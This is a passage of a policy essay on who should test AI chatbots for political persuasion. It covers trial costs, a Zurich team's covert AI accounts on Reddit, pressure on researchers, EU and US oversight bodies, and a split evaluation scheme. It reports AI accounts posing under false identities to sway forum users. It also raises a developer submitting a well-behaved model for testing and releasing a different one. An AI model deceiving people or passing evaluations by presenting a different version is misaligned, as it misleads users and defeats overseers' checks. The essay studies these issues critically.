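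The cost is manageable as well. Suppose people's opinions on the alliance have a standard deviation of 25 points on a hundred-point scale, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference between a chatbot group and a control group at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 2² = 2,450

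The test needs 7,350 people, divided into a group that hears the case for joining, a group that hears the case against, and a control group. Paying them £5 each would cost about £37,000, plus salaries and computing. AISI tested far more models and questions with its 77,000 volunteers, but a university could afford to test one chatbot on a few topics before a referendum.

Academic status doesn't make researchers behave well, however. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum with several million members where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

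In one version of the experiment, another model first guessed each target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so the chatbot could adapt its argument. The researchers falsely told a model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. In a draft of their results, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

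The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but could not require them to do so.

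The researchers rightly argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI. But to make the test realistic, the team deceived strangers with false identities, which is the kind of behavior a persuasion test is supposed to detect. Those identities would count as manipulation under Google DeepMind's definition, and they look a lot like the ones GCHQ taught its staff to build.

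The researchers at least disclosed the episode themselves within months, whereas Reuters had to uncover the Pentagon's vaccine campaign years later. A university that tests chatbots for a government should still need binding approval from an ethics committee, and shouldn't experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part. If researchers have to hide an experiment's exact purpose, as they do in many psychology studies, they can get general consent first and explain the rest at the end.

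### Political pressure on researchers

Universities are less independent of the government when they study something that it or its supporters dislike. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied abuse of social media and helped to run the Election Integrity Partnership, which reported posts to platforms during the 2020 election. Republicans in Congress then demanded its records, and conservative activists sued. The legal bills ran into millions of dollars. By June 2024 Stanford had let several staff go, including Renée DiResta, who later traced the Pentagon-linked news sites. The partnership had also said by then that it wouldn't work on future elections. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said the work on child safety would continue.

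In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation, along with many on diversity. It said it would not support work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech.

In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed already lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Elon Musk's company X had earlier sued Ahmed's group over its research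 and lost in a trial court.

These cases are slightly weaker evidence about chatbot testing than they appear. Most of the people involved had reported posts, rated websites or written regulations, so critics could reasonably see them as taking part in moderation, not only studying it. A psychologist who measures how much a chatbot influences volunteers isn't asking anyone to remove content. The cancelled grants are a more relevant warning because they affected research directly.

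If a university found that a popular American chatbot argued much better for one party than for the other, politicians on both sides would want to know who had paid for the study. A tenured professor might withstand that scrutiny, but a research team whose salaries come from one grant might lose its funding. Running the same test in several countries with separate sources of money would help, since the US government can't easily cut a Polish university's budget.

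### The European regulator

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of the most capable general-purpose models and has legal powers that the non-profits lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require technical access, including to source code. It can also make a company reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

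The ban on manipulative AI applies to finished systems such as chatbots, not to the models underneath. National authorities normally enforce it, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. But where the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Act has the AI Office in Brussels supervise the chatbot. The AI Office is therefore likely to handle the most important cases.

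Regulators can hire outside experts. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on harmful manipulation. A regulator that buys its tests from universities and specialist firms doesn't need to recruit 77,000 volunteers itself, but it does need enough staff to notice a bad test. Without them, an agency can end up deferring to outside experts, as NIST did to the NSA over encryption.

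The AI Office doesn't run spies or influence operations, so it lacks the conflict of interest that most worries critics of GCHQ and the NSA. But it is part of the Commission, which has political interests. If a chatbot produced persuasive arguments for a country to leave the EU, the Commission would be judging arguments against its own interests. Its officials also face outside pressure. Since the American visa ban on Breton, anyone in Brussels thinking of fining an American developer has to consider that the US could retaliate against them personally.

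### Defence research centres and the American bills

Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the cyber standard. In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, she proposes that federally funded research and development centres act as assessors between the developers and the agencies. These centres are private or university-run laboratories that work under long-term government contracts. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre at MITRE. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud-computing services after an outside assessment.

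This is a good answer to Liu's worry about technical mistakes at the NSA, but a much weaker one to the conflict of interest over persuasion. The Defense Department would choose the centres, and she counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. One of them, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has done mathematics for the NSA for decades. A laboratory that depends on the Pentagon for its income would find it awkward to call a persuasive chatbot that the Pentagon favoured dangerous. Her proposal is about cyber capabilities and does not require a government to use the same design for persuasion.

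Congress has been considering more ambitious designs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from late 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require official approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. According to LawAI, an earlier draft law would similarly have had third-party companies audit developers under CAISI's supervision. That draft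 would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry that doesn't exist yet. This seems right for tests of hacking, but for tests of persuasion it depends on who is in office. The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary block a release, and the secretary is a politician whose president may be running for re-election. Staff at the department's existing testing centre have already been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

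Evaluators who work inside a company would see far more than outsiders do, but after a few years they might start to think like its staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, cites the oversight of large banks as a model for such examiners. Under the proposal, NIST would set hazard levels together with the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. The levels would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not manipulation. Leaving out manipulation is probably wise, since intelligence officials would help write the levels.

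The table compares the main candidates as judges of persuasion.

| Judge | Access before release | Skill in human experiments | Who pays | Legal position | Openness | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | Good at Google, uneven elsewhere | Its customers | Strong | Publishes what it chooses | Sales and government contracts |
| Non-profit evaluator | By agreement | Little so far | Donors, some clients | Weak without an agreement | Good, but companies may review reports | Loss of access |
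| University | Rare | Strong | Grants | Weak when testing safeguards | Strong | Cancelled grants, subpoenas |
| EU AI Office | By law | Buys it in | EU budget | Strong | Limited by trade secrets | The Commission's interests, Washington |
| Defence research centre | Through the agencies | Mostly technical | Defense Department | Strong | Often classified | Its sponsor |
| Evaluators under the SAFE draft | By law | Would have to hire | Congress | Strong | Undecided | The commerce secretary |

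The bodies with the strongest legal access tend to be closest to politicians, while universities have the right skills but little power, which is a reason to divide the work between them.

### Dividing the work

Suppose Britain wanted to test a chatbot before the referendum on the military alliance. GCHQ would describe how hostile states run influence operations, including the false identities they use and the arguments they push. An independent institute, with its own budget and university partners, would turn this description into a test. It would publish its definition of manipulation in advance, run the experiment and release the results. A civilian regulator would set the limits before seeing any scores, then decide what to do about the chatbot.

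The institute has the chatbot argue to one group of volunteers that they should join, and to another that they should not. In this invented result, it moves the first group by 9 points and the second by 8, a difference that could be chance. But 15 percent of its checkable claims against joining are false, compared with 5 percent of those in favour, and it tells neither group that a company with defence contracts is sponsoring it. The regulator has no reason to make the chatbot less persuasive, but it can reasonably require the sponsor's name and ask the developer to explain the false claims. GCHQ plays no part in judging whether the arguments were fair.

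GCHQ could still distort the institute's work through its choice of example threats. If 18 of its 20 examples were arguments against the alliance, the institute would spend most of its time looking for faults on that side. Testing the opposite argument each time corrects for that, but it doesn't help with examples GCHQ leaves out, such as a technique that an ally or the National Cyber Force uses. The institute should therefore also take suggestions from journalists and foreign researchers, and be free to ignore GCHQ's.

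The institute's staff would have opinions too. If most of them opposed the alliance, they might be quicker to see exaggeration in arguments for it. They might also prefer dramatic results, because these bring attention and grants. Using graders from both sides would reveal some of this bias, and a second team could repeat the experiment at about the same cost. Neither remedy helps much if both teams share assumptions about what counts as a fair argument, so people outside the profession, preferably in parliament, need to approve the definition of one.

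The developer could submit a well-behaved version of its model for testing and release a different one. The institute can check for this by repeating part of the test as an ordinary customer after the release. Some developers will also worry about handing an unreleased model to a university. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without seeing it. Tools like these could let the institute test a model without the developer handing it over or the institute revealing its questions.

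The regulator would have the most power and could misuse it most simply, by waiting. It could act within a week on a finding that embarrassed the government and delay acting on one that helped the government until after the vote. A fixed deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make this harder. Ministers would also find it difficult to ask quietly for an exception if the chatbot had breached a limit the regulator published in advance.

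A divided system would be slower than the NSA working alone, and after a failure each body could blame the others, with GCHQ saying it had warned the institute and the institute saying it had told the regulator. The separation could also be nominal. If the prime minister can appoint and dismiss the heads of both the institute and the regulator, the three bodies may reach the same judgment a single body would have. AISI has the people to fill the institute's role, but it would first have to stop being part of a government department, or at least get a director with a fixed term whom ministers couldn't remove over an unwelcome result.
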